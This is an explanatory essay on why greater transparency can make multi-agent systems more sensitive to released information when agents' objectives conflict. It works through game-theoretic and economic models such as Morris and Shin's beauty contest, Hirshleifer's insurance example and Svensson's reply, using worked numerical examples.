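# Why transparency in multi-agent systems can increase sensitivity to released information when agents' objectives conflict

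## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A multi-agent system is a group of decision makers, whether people, firms or computer programs, in which each one's result depends partly on what the others do. Examples include drivers on a road network, traders on an exchange and software agents that bargain for their owners. Transparency means how much, how precisely and how soon the agents can observe the system's state or each other's actions.

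Most people expect more transparency to be better. Gensler (2022), then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, named transparency, access and fair dealing as tools for keeping financial markets competitive. On this view, transparency reduces information asymmetries, where one party knows something relevant that another does not. The expectation is correct for someone who decides alone. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) starts with this case, in which a person with better information can choose an action that better fits the circumstances, whether or not anyone else has the information. At worst, the information is useless and the person ignores it.

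In their survey of related work for *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) grant that transparency is generally seen as positive because people expect it to improve "information access and opportunity for participants". But they write that agents' objectives may not align with each other or with social welfare, "causing the [multi-agent system] to be more sensitive to released information".

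The paper attributes this claim to "literature in the financial domain" and does not prove it. It cites a study of why central banks fall silent before policy meetings and two studies of how much a central bank should reveal if it wants to limit inflation. Its own contribution is a simulated stock market that varies the delay before traders learn of past trades. The simulation does not vary how far the traders' objectives conflict, so even a clear result could not show that conflict makes a system more sensitive to released information.

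An earlier version of this worry appears in *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), which argued that accurate information about a shared system lets each agent pursue its own agenda more efficiently, possibly making the outcome worse for the whole. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, Collins and colleagues) repeats the point and adds that transparency helps agents cooperate when their incentives align. The newest restatement, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), concerns agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the paper, these agents' choices depend more strongly on what others have done once they can see it, and whether the group benefits depends on whether the choice that attracts the individual also serves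 the group.

Weller worries about harm, which can occur without an unusually large reaction from anyone. The 2024 sentence is about the size of the reaction, and a large reaction can be good. When a fire alarm rings, for example, everyone should leave the building, and that response is about as sensitive to released information as a group's can be. Evidence that agents react strongly therefore does not establish that they react more strongly than is good for them as a group.

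### Four things called transparency

When several boats fish the same lake, their crews might learn how many fish are left (the state of the system), the catch limits and what each crew earns per kilo (the rules and payoffs), or where the other boats went (information about actions). They might learn any of these the same evening or only at the end of the season.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has names for two of these. Arefizadeh, Bolouki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Partial Observability Approach for the Optimal Transparency Problem in Multi-Agent Systems* that a game has complete information when every player knows the rules, the available actions and the payoffs. It has perfect information when every player also sees the latest moves. Chess has both, but rock-paper-scissors has only complete information because the players move at the same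 time. Arefizadeh and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the extent of either.

Dwarakanath and colleagues mean something else by it. They divide the state of the system at time t into a part s_I that all agents see at once and a part s_D that they see only after a delay δ. What an agent observes at time t is then

o(t) = [ s_I(t), s_D(t − δ) ]

Zero delay means full transparency, and a longer delay means less transparency. In their market, the delayed information is the prices and volumes of completed trades. They distinguish this from research in which transparency means knowing other agents' actions. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, because completed trades are other agents' actions, and a trader who sees them sooner also learns sooner how rivals are behaving.

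Experimenters can separate the kinds of transparency more cleanly than regulators, who tend to change several things together. Ilami and Heydari let their agents see one another's past actions but never the payoffs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, discloses both sides' project details in one set-up and, in a smaller variant, also discloses what each side is rewarded for. In regulation, the news report *Gensler calls for enhanced US bond market transparency* describes a proposal to shorten the delay in reporting bond trades, which would release the same facts sooner, and another to publish trades in US government bonds, which would let the public see more.

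Information released earlier is often less accurate. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade-balance figures because errors in the monthly numbers were adding too much volatility to financial prices. The switch reduced transparency in the sense of speed but increased it in the sense of precision.

Transparency also depends on the observer. Woodgate and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as transparent to B to the degree that B can observe the relevant information about it. The same fact can therefore be transparent to one trader and opaque to the rest. The claim about sensitivity concerns what the agents inside the system can observe. Much of the writing on transparency in AI is instead about what a person can learn about why an algorithm reached its decision. Most of the eight types of transparency that Weller lists are of this kind.

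### Signals, and three meanings of sensitivity

A signal is a piece of information about something uncertain, usually with some error in it. A private signal reaches only one agent, like the reading on your balcony thermometer. A public signal is one that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees, like the weather forecast on the evening news. An email sent to a hundred people by blind copy is not public in this sense, because no recipient can tell that the others have it. A public signal therefore gives each agent information about the uncertain thing itself, such as the weather, and about what everyone else now believes about it.

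A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, where the variance is the average squared error if the signal is right on average. The precision of the public signal is p, and that of each private signal is q. A public forecast with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 degrees has p = 1/4, and one with a typical error of 1 degree has p = 1, so halving the typical error quadruples the precision.

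Now take an ice-cream seller who stocks up each morning for some planned temperature, a mixture of the forecast and the balcony reading:

planned temperature = w × public signal + (1 − w) × private signal

The weight on the public signal is w. If w is 0.75, the forecast is 24 degrees and the balcony reading is 20, the seller plans for 23. If the forecast were one degree higher, the plan would be 0.75 degrees higher. Sensitivity, in its most direct sense, is this response of actions to the signal.

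People also use "sensitivity" to mean something different, the volatility that errors in the signal cause. If the forecast is too high, every seller in town overstocks on the same day, and the mistakes do not cancel. Some balcony thermometers read too high and others too low, so their errors make the sellers differ from one another but hardly change the town's total. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) attribute aggregate volatility to errors in public information and dispersion across agents to errors in private information.

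Response and volatility can move in opposite directions. When all sellers use the same weight, the typical size of their shared mistake is w times the typical error of the forecast. Some invented numbers:

| Typical error of the forecast (degrees) | Weight w | Typical shared mistake (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

In the second and third rows, the forecast is better than in the first, and the sellers rely on it more. Their shared mistake grows with the slightly better forecast but shrinks with the much better one. Increased volatility in prices or actions is therefore poor evidence of how strongly agents respond, unless we also know something about the size of the errors.

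The remaining meaning is the change in welfare when the signal becomes more precise, which economists call the value of information. It is never negative for a person who decides alone, but it can be negative among several agents. Its sign cannot be inferred from w or the volatility. Angeletos and Pavan warn that it would not be wise to "give a normative connotation" to high sensitivity and high volatility, though they call it "tempting."

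Whether a response is excessive depends on a benchmark. Suppose the agents could meet before any information arrives and agree on how each will later use what it learns, without being able to share it. The rule that gives them the highest expected welfare puts some weight w* on the public signal. A response is excessive when w, the weight the agents actually put on that signal, is larger than w*. Otherwise it is merely strong. Morris and Shin rely on a comparison of this kind when they write that public information can be "too effective" in influencing actions.

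The 2024 sentence does not specify which meaning of sensitivity it uses. "More sensitive to released information" most naturally means response. But the study it cites on central-bank silence is about market volatility, and the other two cited studies examine how much openness best limits inflation, which is closer to a question about the value of information.

### Conflict among agents, and conflict with social welfare

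An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. When everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver does better by switching to the right. An equilibrium can still be bad for the agents in it, often because of externalities. An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on others that the agent does not take into account, such as the delay a driver causes the cars behind by joining a crowded motorway.

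Calling an equilibrium bad requires a measure of social welfare. Arefizadeh and colleagues use the usual one, the sum of all the agents' payoffs. Dwarakanath and colleagues instead multiply the average payoff by a measure of equality. For two agents, one of their two versions equals the square root of the product of the payoffs. If a release of information changes the payoffs from 5 and 5 to 10 and 2, the sum rises from 10 to 12 but this measure falls from 5 to about 4.5, so whether transparency reduced welfare depends on which measure is used.

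The 2024 sentence mentions two conflicts, one among the agents' goals and the other between what the agents choose in equilibrium and what would maximise social welfare.

Agents are in conflict unless they rank all outcomes the same way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, caution that goals can look similar and still conflict. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals but are rivals, whereas teammates who win or lose together have identical goals. Those teammates can still fail by choosing actions that do not fit together, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination.

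Two firms that agree to raise their prices both want the plan, but consumers pay for it. The plan conflicts with social welfare even though the firms don't conflict with each other. Hammond and colleagues treat such collusion as a separate failure, in which agents cooperate in a way that the rest of society does not want. The failure shows up only if the measure of welfare includes consumers and not just the two firms' profits.

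Agents' goals can also conflict in ways that benefit others. Firms that undercut one another's prices have sharply opposed goals, and their customers benefit. The overfished lake has both kinds of conflict, because each crew wants the larger share of the catch and together they take more than the stock can bear. An argument that begins "when agents' objectives conflict" may therefore hold for the lake but not for the price war.

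### Strategic complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements when an agent wants to do more of something because others do more of it. At a concert, once the people in front stand up, those behind want to stand too. Actions are strategic substitutes when an agent wants to do less because others do more, as when people avoid a crowded beach. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined both terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985) for firms that must anticipate how competitors will react to a more aggressive strategy.

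The terms "complements" and "substitutes" describe only how one agent's best choice moves with the others' choices, not whether the agents' objectives agree. Two countries in an arms race are opponents, but their weapons purchases are complements because each buys more when the other does. Efforts can also be substitutes between agents who agree completely. If two flatmates care only about having a clean kitchen, each has less reason to clean when the other has already done the dishes.

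## Why the same information helps a team and can hurt rivals

### Deciding alone

Suppose a person can bet on which of two equally likely states of the world is true. A correct bet pays 4, a wrong bet loses 10, and not betting pays 3. Without information, betting loses 3 on average, so the person declines and gets 3. Someone who learns the state bets correctly and gets 4, so the information is worth 1.

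Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the decision theorist Leonard Savage's reason why free information never harms a lone decision maker: "the person is free to ignore the observation". In symbols, if a is an action, x the state, u(a, x) the payoff and y the signal, then

E[ max over a of E( u(a, x) | y ) ] ≥ max over a of E[ u(a, x) ]

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who sees y and then picks the best action. The right side is the expected payoff of someone who has to pick the same action whatever y is. The first person could always take the second person's action, which would yield the right side, so the left side can't be smaller.

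In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) states his theorem for finitely many states and signals. Source A is at least as good as source B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbled version of A, meaning that someone with A's signals could imitate B by adding random noise. For example, suppose a test for two equally likely states is right 90% of the time. Flipping its result at random one time in eight gives a test that is right 80% of the time (0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8), so the owner of the better test can do whatever the owner of the worse one can. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because a farmer may prefer a rain forecast while a sailor prefers a wind forecast.

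The result extends to decisions made one after another. Dwarakanath and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) for the finding that a single agent's total reward rises with how much it can observe. This holds for the kind of transparency they study, a shorter delay, because an agent with enough memory can receive data at once, store them for five minutes, and act as if they had arrived late.

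All this assumes an ideal decision maker, who, according to Wheeler, must update beliefs by the rules of probability, keep the same preferences and expect to choose the best option afterwards. He argues that even a lone decision maker may not want free information if they hold a range of probabilities, such as "between 10 and 90 per cent", instead of a single number.

### Deciding as a team

In economics, a team is a group whose members may know different things and control different decisions but share one payoff. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) describes the task as choosing rules for what information to gather and how to act on it. Groves notes that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest.

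A team's joint plan gives each member a rule for choosing an action based on what that member observes. When a member learns something new, every old plan is still available because the member's rule can ignore the new information. The team's best plan is therefore at least as good as before. This is Savage's argument applied to a team instead of one person. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) report in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya extended Blackwell's theorem to two-player teams.

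The argument assumes that the team picks its best joint plan, but teammates can fail to coordinate. Two friends who always meet at the station may miss each other if they both hear that two better meeting places have opened, because they share a goal but haven't agreed on how to respond to the news. Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, found that information can hurt even in coordination games, where one would expect a public announcement to help.

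### The same game with different objectives

In a two-player version of the bet from the start of this section, each player's choice affects the other player. Each player either cooperates or guesses which of the two states holds.

- If both cooperate, each gets 3.
- A player who guesses right against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0.
- If both guess right, each gets 1.
- A player who guesses wrong gets −10, and the other player gets what they would have got if the guesser had cooperated.

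Without information, a guess against a cooperator yields −3 on average, as before. Guessing is no better against another guesser, so both players cooperate and get 3.

Suppose both players learn the state. Guessing now yields more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other guesses. Both players therefore guess, and each gets 1. The information has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

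If only one player learns the state, that player guesses and gets 4. A blind guess is too risky for the other player, who still does best by cooperating and gets 0.

In a team version of the game, each player receives the average of the two payoffs above, and everything else stays the same. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 to each player, but guessing right against a cooperator is worth only 2, the average of 4 and 0. If the other player guesses right, cooperating is worth 2 and guessing right is worth 1. An informed player therefore cooperates in every case, so the news has no effect.

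| Who knows the state | Each player keeps their own payoff | Each player gets the average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Only one | 4 (informed) and 0 | 3 and 3 |

Conflicting objectives make the system more sensitive to released information here. The rivals' actions follow the announcement exactly, while the team's actions do not depend on it. The rivals' response is also excessive, because ignoring the announcement and cooperating would maximise the sum of payoffs.

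The damage comes from an externality. A player who learns the state gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3, whether or not the other player is also informed. When both learn it, each gains 1 and loses 3, for a net loss of 2. Dwarakanath and colleagues mention a related pattern among drivers, who may gain from traffic information that nobody else has and lose when everyone has it.

The conflict can also be partial, with each player putting weight k on the other's payoff and 1 − k on their own. Setting k = 0 gives the rivals, and k = 1/2 gives the team. Against a cooperator, an informed player's weighted payoff is 3 from cooperating and 4(1 − k) from guessing. Against a guesser, it is 4k from cooperating and 1 from guessing. In both cases, guessing is better when k is below 1/4 and cooperating is better when k is above it. So below 1/4 the players react fully to the news and lose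 2 each, and above it they don't react. In this game, making the players slightly more selfish usually doesn't change their sensitivity to the news, but near the threshold it can change it greatly.

*Sending Information to Interactive Receivers Playing a Generalized Prisoners' Dilemma* (Eliaz and Serrano, 2010) studies a richer game of this kind. In its example, three states are equally likely, and a different action is the selfish one in each. Players who know nothing choose the same action every time, so they are selfish only some of the time, and their payoffs add up to 8/3 on average. When both players know the state, they choose the selfish action and get 0. The best policy for a planner who knows the state and cannot lie is partial disclosure that treats the two identical players differently. The planner tells one player whether the third state holds and tells the other nothing, which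 raises the average total to 3.

### Why a player cannot simply ignore the news

In the guessing game, both players would be better off if they could ignore the announcement. But neither can credibly promise to ignore it, because any player who knows the state gains 1 by using it. A lone decision maker never has this problem, because they have no reason to ignore useful information.

Letting players refuse the news does not solve the problem either. Suppose each player decides privately whether to look. If neither looks, both get 3. If only one looks, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both look, they get 1 each. This choice is also a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by looking whatever the other does, so both look and get 1 instead of 3.

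In other games, a player does worse because others know that the player is informed. Wheeler describes an example by the game theorist Martin Osborne in which player 1 chooses between a safe action, which always yields 1, and a trusting action, which yields 2 if player 2 takes a moderate action and 0 otherwise. Player 2 can instead take either of two bolder actions, each of which is best for player 2 in one state and worthless in the other. When neither player knows the state, player 2 chooses the moderate action, player 1 trusts, and both get 2. If player 2 alone learns the state and player 1 knows this, player 1 expects a bold action and plays safe. Player 1 then gets 1 and player 2 gets at most 1.5, so both do worse than when neither knew the state. If player 2 could learn the state secretly, player 1 would still trust and player 2 would get 3.

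Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual account of such losses compares the equilibria of two different games, one in which the player is informed and one in which the player is not. Neyman places both situations inside one larger game and shows that a player cannot then lose if that player's information improves and everyone else's stays the same. This helps explain the loss in Osborne's example, where player 1's information also changes because player 1 learns that player 2 knows the state. But it does not rule out losses from transparency, since a public release informs everyone and lets everyone know that the others are informed.

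Being visibly uninformed can therefore be an advantage, and laboratory subjects seem to understand this, at least in part. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of subjects two possible games. Each subject chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game they were playing, and their partner was told of this choice before play began. The subjects recognised that turning down the information could make the partner more cooperative. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), one player demanded a share of a sum, and the other could commit beforehand not to see the demand. A responder who sees a demand for nine tenths does best to ask for the remaining tenth, which gives the first player a reason to demand a large share. Committing not to look removes that reason, but subjects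 took a long time to learn to do it.

### News that destroys insurance

Information can also do harm when nobody uses it to gain at someone else's expense. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed this for people who want to share a risk.

Two farmers have equal chances of being the one who harvests 100 sacks while the other harvests nothing. Their utility, which measures how much a harvest is worth to them, is the square root of the number of sacks they receive, so each extra sack adds less than the one before. They can insure each other by agreeing to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50 sacks and a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

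If an accurate forecast reveals who will be lucky before the farmers sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign and ends up with a utility of 10, while the other gets 0. Before the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is therefore 5, the same as from a guaranteed 25 sacks. Each would pay up to 25 of their 50 insured sacks to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer concluded more generally that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the future before they trade.

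The forecast does harm only if it arrives before the contract is binding. Even then, it would be harmless if the farmers shared a household and cared equally about each other, because the lucky one would hand over half the harvest anyway. Two separate farmers both want the contract before the forecast, but their interests are opposed afterwards, so the forecast exposes the conflict between them.

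Early news can also be useful if people can act on it, for instance by planting a different crop. Hirshleifer notes that this gain must be weighed against the added risk. In the farmers' case, a lucky harvest of H sacks without insurance gives each farmer an expected utility of √H / 2, which reaches 7.07 only when H is 200. The forecast would therefore have to double the harvest to make up for the lost insurance.

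In Hirshleifer's other main example, everyone in a community owns the same amount of corn and has the same tastes and beliefs. Next year's harvest will be 200 units per person with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. People can trade claims to corn that is delivered only if the harvest is poor. When everyone learns that the harvest will be poor, the price of such a claim jumps from 0.5 to 1.25 units of today's corn. But because people are all alike, they have no reason to trade, so everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway and expected utility stays at 9.54. If only one person learned about the harvest in advance, that person could trade at the old prices and reach an expected utility of 10.21. Prices can therefore react strongly to a release that neither helps nor harms the community, while individuals have good reason to pay to hear it first.

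### Full agreement and full opposition

In *Positive value of information in games* (2003), Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir looked for the games in which more information always helps. Their condition is that, among the payoffs the players could reach with the better information, only one combination is Pareto efficient, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more.

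The guessing game with separate payoffs doesn't meet this condition, because 3 and 3, 4 and 0, and 0 and 4 are all Pareto efficient. With averaged payoffs it does, since 3 and 3 is then the best result for both players. The condition is weaker than having identical goals, because players may disagree about which of two bad outcomes is worse as long as they agree on the best one. A game that meets it can still have poor equilibria alongside the good one, as in the problem of the two friends.

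When several combinations of payoffs are Pareto efficient, players disagree about which outcome is best, and more information can harm some of them. The paper proves that for any such set of possible payoffs (with some technical restrictions), one can construct a game in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Whether information does harm in a particular game depends on the game's details.

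In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in two-player poker. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) prove that, in a broad class of these games, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it, even though the players' interests are completely opposed. Pęski had already proved this for finite games.

Their 2022 paper warns that even in zero-sum games, being able to ignore information is not enough to show that having it can't hurt a player, because the opponent may play differently once the player is informed. The player is protected because, in zero-sum games specifically, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value whatever the opponent does. An informed player can still use the old strategy and keep that guarantee.

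When two players' payoffs always have the same sum, releasing information to both may help one and hurt the other, but it cannot leave both worse off. The system can still be very sensitive to the information. Turning a poker player's card face up, for example, could change every bet at the table, but it would only move money from one player to the other. Bassan and colleagues add that this result also requires the players to hold common beliefs, and that even small departures from these assumptions can give players a reason to refuse information.

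The protection also extends to two teams with exactly opposed goals, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show in the 2022 paper. But if the contest between the teams is not zero-sum, it can fail even when the members of each team share a goal. In their counterexample, two teams each try to name a hidden number between 0 and 1. A team's loss grows with the size of its error, and is at least 2 whenever the other team is exactly right. When nobody has any information, both teams say one half, which is practically never exactly right, and each team's average loss is 1/6. If everyone knows the number, both teams name it and each loses 2. The rules are artificial, but they show that the shared goal has to include everyone whose choices matter.

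### Harm that comes and goes as interests diverge

When interests are partly shared and partly opposed, everyone can lose when information is released even if nobody miscoordinates, as in the guessing game. But the harm does not always grow as interests move further apart. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2009) shows this with two funders who pay the same agent, such as a charity and a government that support the same research laboratory.

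Both funders benefit from the laboratory's effort, but neither can see it directly. Each has a noisy measure of it and pays a bonus based on that measure. The laboratory dislikes risk, so the funders have to compensate it for bonuses that depend partly on luck. If the funders keep their measures to themselves, funder i sets the bonus rate

bonus rate of i = bᵢ / (1 + r k σᵢ²)

where bᵢ is how much the funder gains from a unit of effort, r is the laboratory's dislike of risk, k sets how quickly effort becomes costly, and σᵢ² is the variance of the error in the funder's measure. The other funder's bonus does not appear in the formula.

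If the funders share their measures, each can base its bonus on both. This gives them better information about the laboratory's effort, but their bonuses become strategic substitutes, meaning each funder pays less when the other pays more. The less interested funder can free-ride on the other's bonus, and the laboratory may then work less.

The balance depends on how unequal the funders' interests are. The table applies the formulas in Maier and Ottaviani to one invented case, with r = k = 1, error variances of 4 and 1, and a combined benefit of 1 per unit of effort. Welfare is the sum of the funders' and the laboratory's payoffs.

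| Benefit share of the funder with the noisier measure | Welfare without sharing | Welfare with sharing | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2375 | 0.2515 | +0.0140 |
| 20% | 0.2600 | 0.2515 | −0.0085 |
| 1% | 0.2510 | 0.2515 | +0.0005 |

When the two funders benefit equally, sharing information raises welfare. When the less informed funder gets a fifth of the benefit, effort falls from 0.44 to about 0.38 after sharing, which lowers welfare by more than the better information raises it. When that funder gets almost none of the benefit, its information goes nearly unused unless it is shared, so sharing raises welfare again, though only slightly. If the less informed funder gets more of the benefit than the other, sharing always raises welfare.

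Maier and Ottaviani describe sharing as harmful in only a relatively small part of the model's possible settings. They also find that if each funder receives a fixed fraction of their joint surplus, both choose to keep their measures private exactly when sharing would reduce welfare. The players in the guessing game have no such incentive to hold back, because each can gain from the news at the other's expense.

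## Over-reaction to public signals when agents try to match one another

The players in the guessing game use news to gain at each other's expense, but information can also do damage among people who all want the same right answer, if each also wants to stay close to the others. A stock analyst, for example, wants an accurate estimate of a company's value, but can lose a bonus or a job if the estimate is far from everyone else's. The analyst therefore has two reasons to follow the company's published accounts. They contain information about the company, and all the other analysts read them too.

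Morris and Shin built the best-known model of this situation. It is the closest theory in this area to the 2024 claim, because a single parameter, r, sets how much the agents compete, and they respond more to public information as r increases.

### A contest to be near the average

The model has a very large number of agents. Agent i chooses an action aᵢ, such as an estimate of a share's value, without knowing the true value θ. The payoff is

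uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

The first term penalises inaccuracy. In the second term, Lᵢ is the average squared distance between agent i's action and everyone's actions, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over all agents. Agents gain from this term if they are closer to the others than average and lose if they are further away. The weight r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the contest matters relative to accuracy.

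The contest is zero-sum, so only accuracy affects the group's average payoff. If three analysts choose 10, 10 and 13, their average squared distances from all three choices are 3, 3 and 6, with a mean of 4. Before multiplying by r, the first two analysts each gain 1 from the contest and the third loses 2. Morris and Shin define social welfare as the average payoff divided by 1 − r, which equals minus the average squared error.

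They took the contest from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Each agent's best choice is

aᵢ = (1 − r) Eᵢ[θ] + r Eᵢ[ā]

where ā is the average action and Eᵢ is agent i's expectation given what it knows. If everyone knew θ, they would all choose it, and the contest would do no harm. The conflict between the agents' choices and social welfare appears only when they are uncertain.

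The same equation can arise without a contest. Morris and Shin find it in an older economic model of separate local markets, where producers sell more when their own price is high relative to their guess of the average price elsewhere. If supply responds three times as strongly to that gap as demand responds to the local price, r is 0.75. But they see no obvious counterpart in that model to the contest's measure of welfare. In *Public information and the concern for coordination*, Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira let agents choose how much weight to put on matching others.

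### Why the public signal gets extra weight

Every agent sees a public signal y with precision p, and agent i also sees a private signal xᵢ with precision q. All errors are independent. An agent who wanted only to be accurate would weight the signals in proportion to their precision, putting p/(p + q) on the public one. Since only accuracy counts for welfare here, this is also w*, the weight that is best for the group.

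Now suppose all the other agents put weight w on the public signal. Their private errors cancel out over a large group, so the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ. Agent i doesn't know θ and has to use an estimate of it, which makes the best choice

aᵢ = rwy + (1 − rw) Eᵢ[θ]

The estimate Eᵢ[θ] already contains y with weight p/(p + q). The total weight on y is therefore rw + (1 − rw)p/(p + q), and in equilibrium this has to equal w itself. Solving for w gives

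w = p / (p + q(1 − r))

An agent that wants to match others therefore weights the signals as if its private signal had lost a fraction r of its precision. If both signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, the agent gives the public signal a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The extra weight on public information comes from beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose the accounts suggest that a share is worth 24, an analyst's own research suggests 20, and the two are equally precise. The analyst's best estimate is 22. The other analysts' research should average out to the true value, which this analyst estimates at 22, but they have also read the accounts. The analyst therefore expects their average belief to be 23, halfway between 22 and 24. By the same reasoning, the analyst expects them to expect an average belief of 23.5, and each further step brings the figure closer to 24.

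Each step halves the influence of the analyst's own research. In general, the private signal's weight after n steps is (q/(p + q))ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. An analyst who wants to match the others must take all these steps into account, because the others are also trying to match. With r = 0.75, the analyst's best choice is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 20 = 23.2. Morris and Shin stress that this overreaction does not require irrationality.

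Only r changes across the rows of the table. The public signal has precision 0.1 and each private signal has precision 1, so the group's best weight on the public signal is 0.09 in every row.

| r | Weight on the public signal | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | −1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | −2.75 |

The 2024 claim is most directly true here. The more agents care about the contest, the more strongly they respond to the same release, and the further their response exceeds what is best for the group.

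This over-reaction depends on agents wanting to match one another. Morris and Shin also analyze the case where actions are strategic substitutes. If p and q are the precisions of the public and private signals, and ρ measures how strongly each agent reacts against the average action it expects, the public signal's share of the total weight is p/(p + q(1 + ρ)). With equally precise signals, that share is a third when ρ = 1, compared with a half when ρ = 0. Agents who want to differ from one another put more weight on their private signals, so a public release changes their actions less.

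### When a release leaves everyone worse off

An agent's error is w times the public signal's error plus (1 − w) times the private signal's error. Expected welfare is therefore −[w²/p + (1 − w)²/q], which in equilibrium becomes

−(p + q(1 − r)²) / (p + q(1 − r))²

The next table holds r at 0.75 and q at 1 and makes the public signal more precise.

| Precision p | Weight by precision alone | Equilibrium weight | Welfare in equilibrium | Welfare with weights by precision alone |
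|---|---|---|---|---|
| no public signal | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −1.33 | −0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.25 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | −0.41 | −0.33 |

The agents in the second row have strictly more information than those in the first, but they do worse. Of their expected squared error of 1.33, 0.82 comes from the error in the public signal and 0.51 from the errors in the private signals. If they weighted the signals by precision, they would rely a little more on their private signals. The public signal's error would then contribute only 0.08 and the private signals' errors 0.83, for a total of 0.91.

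The agents overreact in every row with a public signal, including those where the release helps. The gap between the two weights is largest at p = 0.5, where the release neither helps nor harms. The gap is the same at p = 1, where the release helps, as at p = 0.25, where it harms. So knowing that a group puts too much weight on a public signal isn't enough to tell whether the group would be better off without it, because that also depends on the size of the signal's error.

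In this model, more precise private signals always raise welfare, and so does a more precise public signal if agents have no private ones. But adding a poor public signal to good private ones can lower welfare. Morris and Shin conclude that the better informed people already are, the more precise an official announcement has to be to do any good.

Morris and Shin also consider a planner who cares about the average action rather than each agent's accuracy, as a central bank might care about total spending. Public signals look much worse under this goal. With 100 agents and equally precise signals, the planner wants them to put only about 1% of the weight on the public signal, because the private errors nearly cancel in the average. Even agents with no interest in matching anyone would put 50% on it. They call this example rather simplistic, since people's private information often comes from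 overlapping sources, and then their errors don't cancel.

### How poor the public signal has to be

Many readers, including *The Economist*, took the result as a warning against central-bank openness. Svensson (2006) replied in a comment titled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. He kept their model exactly as it was and asked which values of p, q and r produce the harm. Making the public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare only if

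p/q < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right side is positive only when r is above one half, so each agent must care more about the contest than about accuracy. Its maximum value is 1/8, at r = 0.75. The condition therefore requires the variance of the public signal's error to be more than eight times that of a single agent's private signal. If r is 5/8 or 7/8, it must be more than 10⅔ times as large. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster.

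The condition applies to small improvements to an existing signal. Svensson derives that publishing a signal gives higher welfare than publishing nothing if p is above q(2r − 1). This threshold is always less than q, so a public signal as precise as the private ones is better than none. But it can be much higher than 1/8 of the private precision, reaching half at r = 0.75 and nine tenths at r = 0.95. When p is between the two thresholds, as at p = 0.25 in the table above, a small improvement to the signal raises welfare, but removing the signal would raise it more.

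Svensson adds that public information about the economy cannot realistically be abolished, because some always exists. That seems right for central banks, but the designer of a new trading platform or system of software agents may be able to choose between publishing a rough indicator and publishing nothing, so the higher bar applies to them.

Much then depends on who knows more about the subject. In their original paper, Morris and Shin pointed out that central bankers know their own intentions very well but aren't obviously better than anyone else at judging the right level of share prices.

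### When everyone's information shares the same mistake

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, but noted that the bar for publishing can be quite high when r is close to 1. They also discussed an assumption both sides had made, that the errors in different signals are unrelated. If a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold, private signals and the public signal may all contain the same error.

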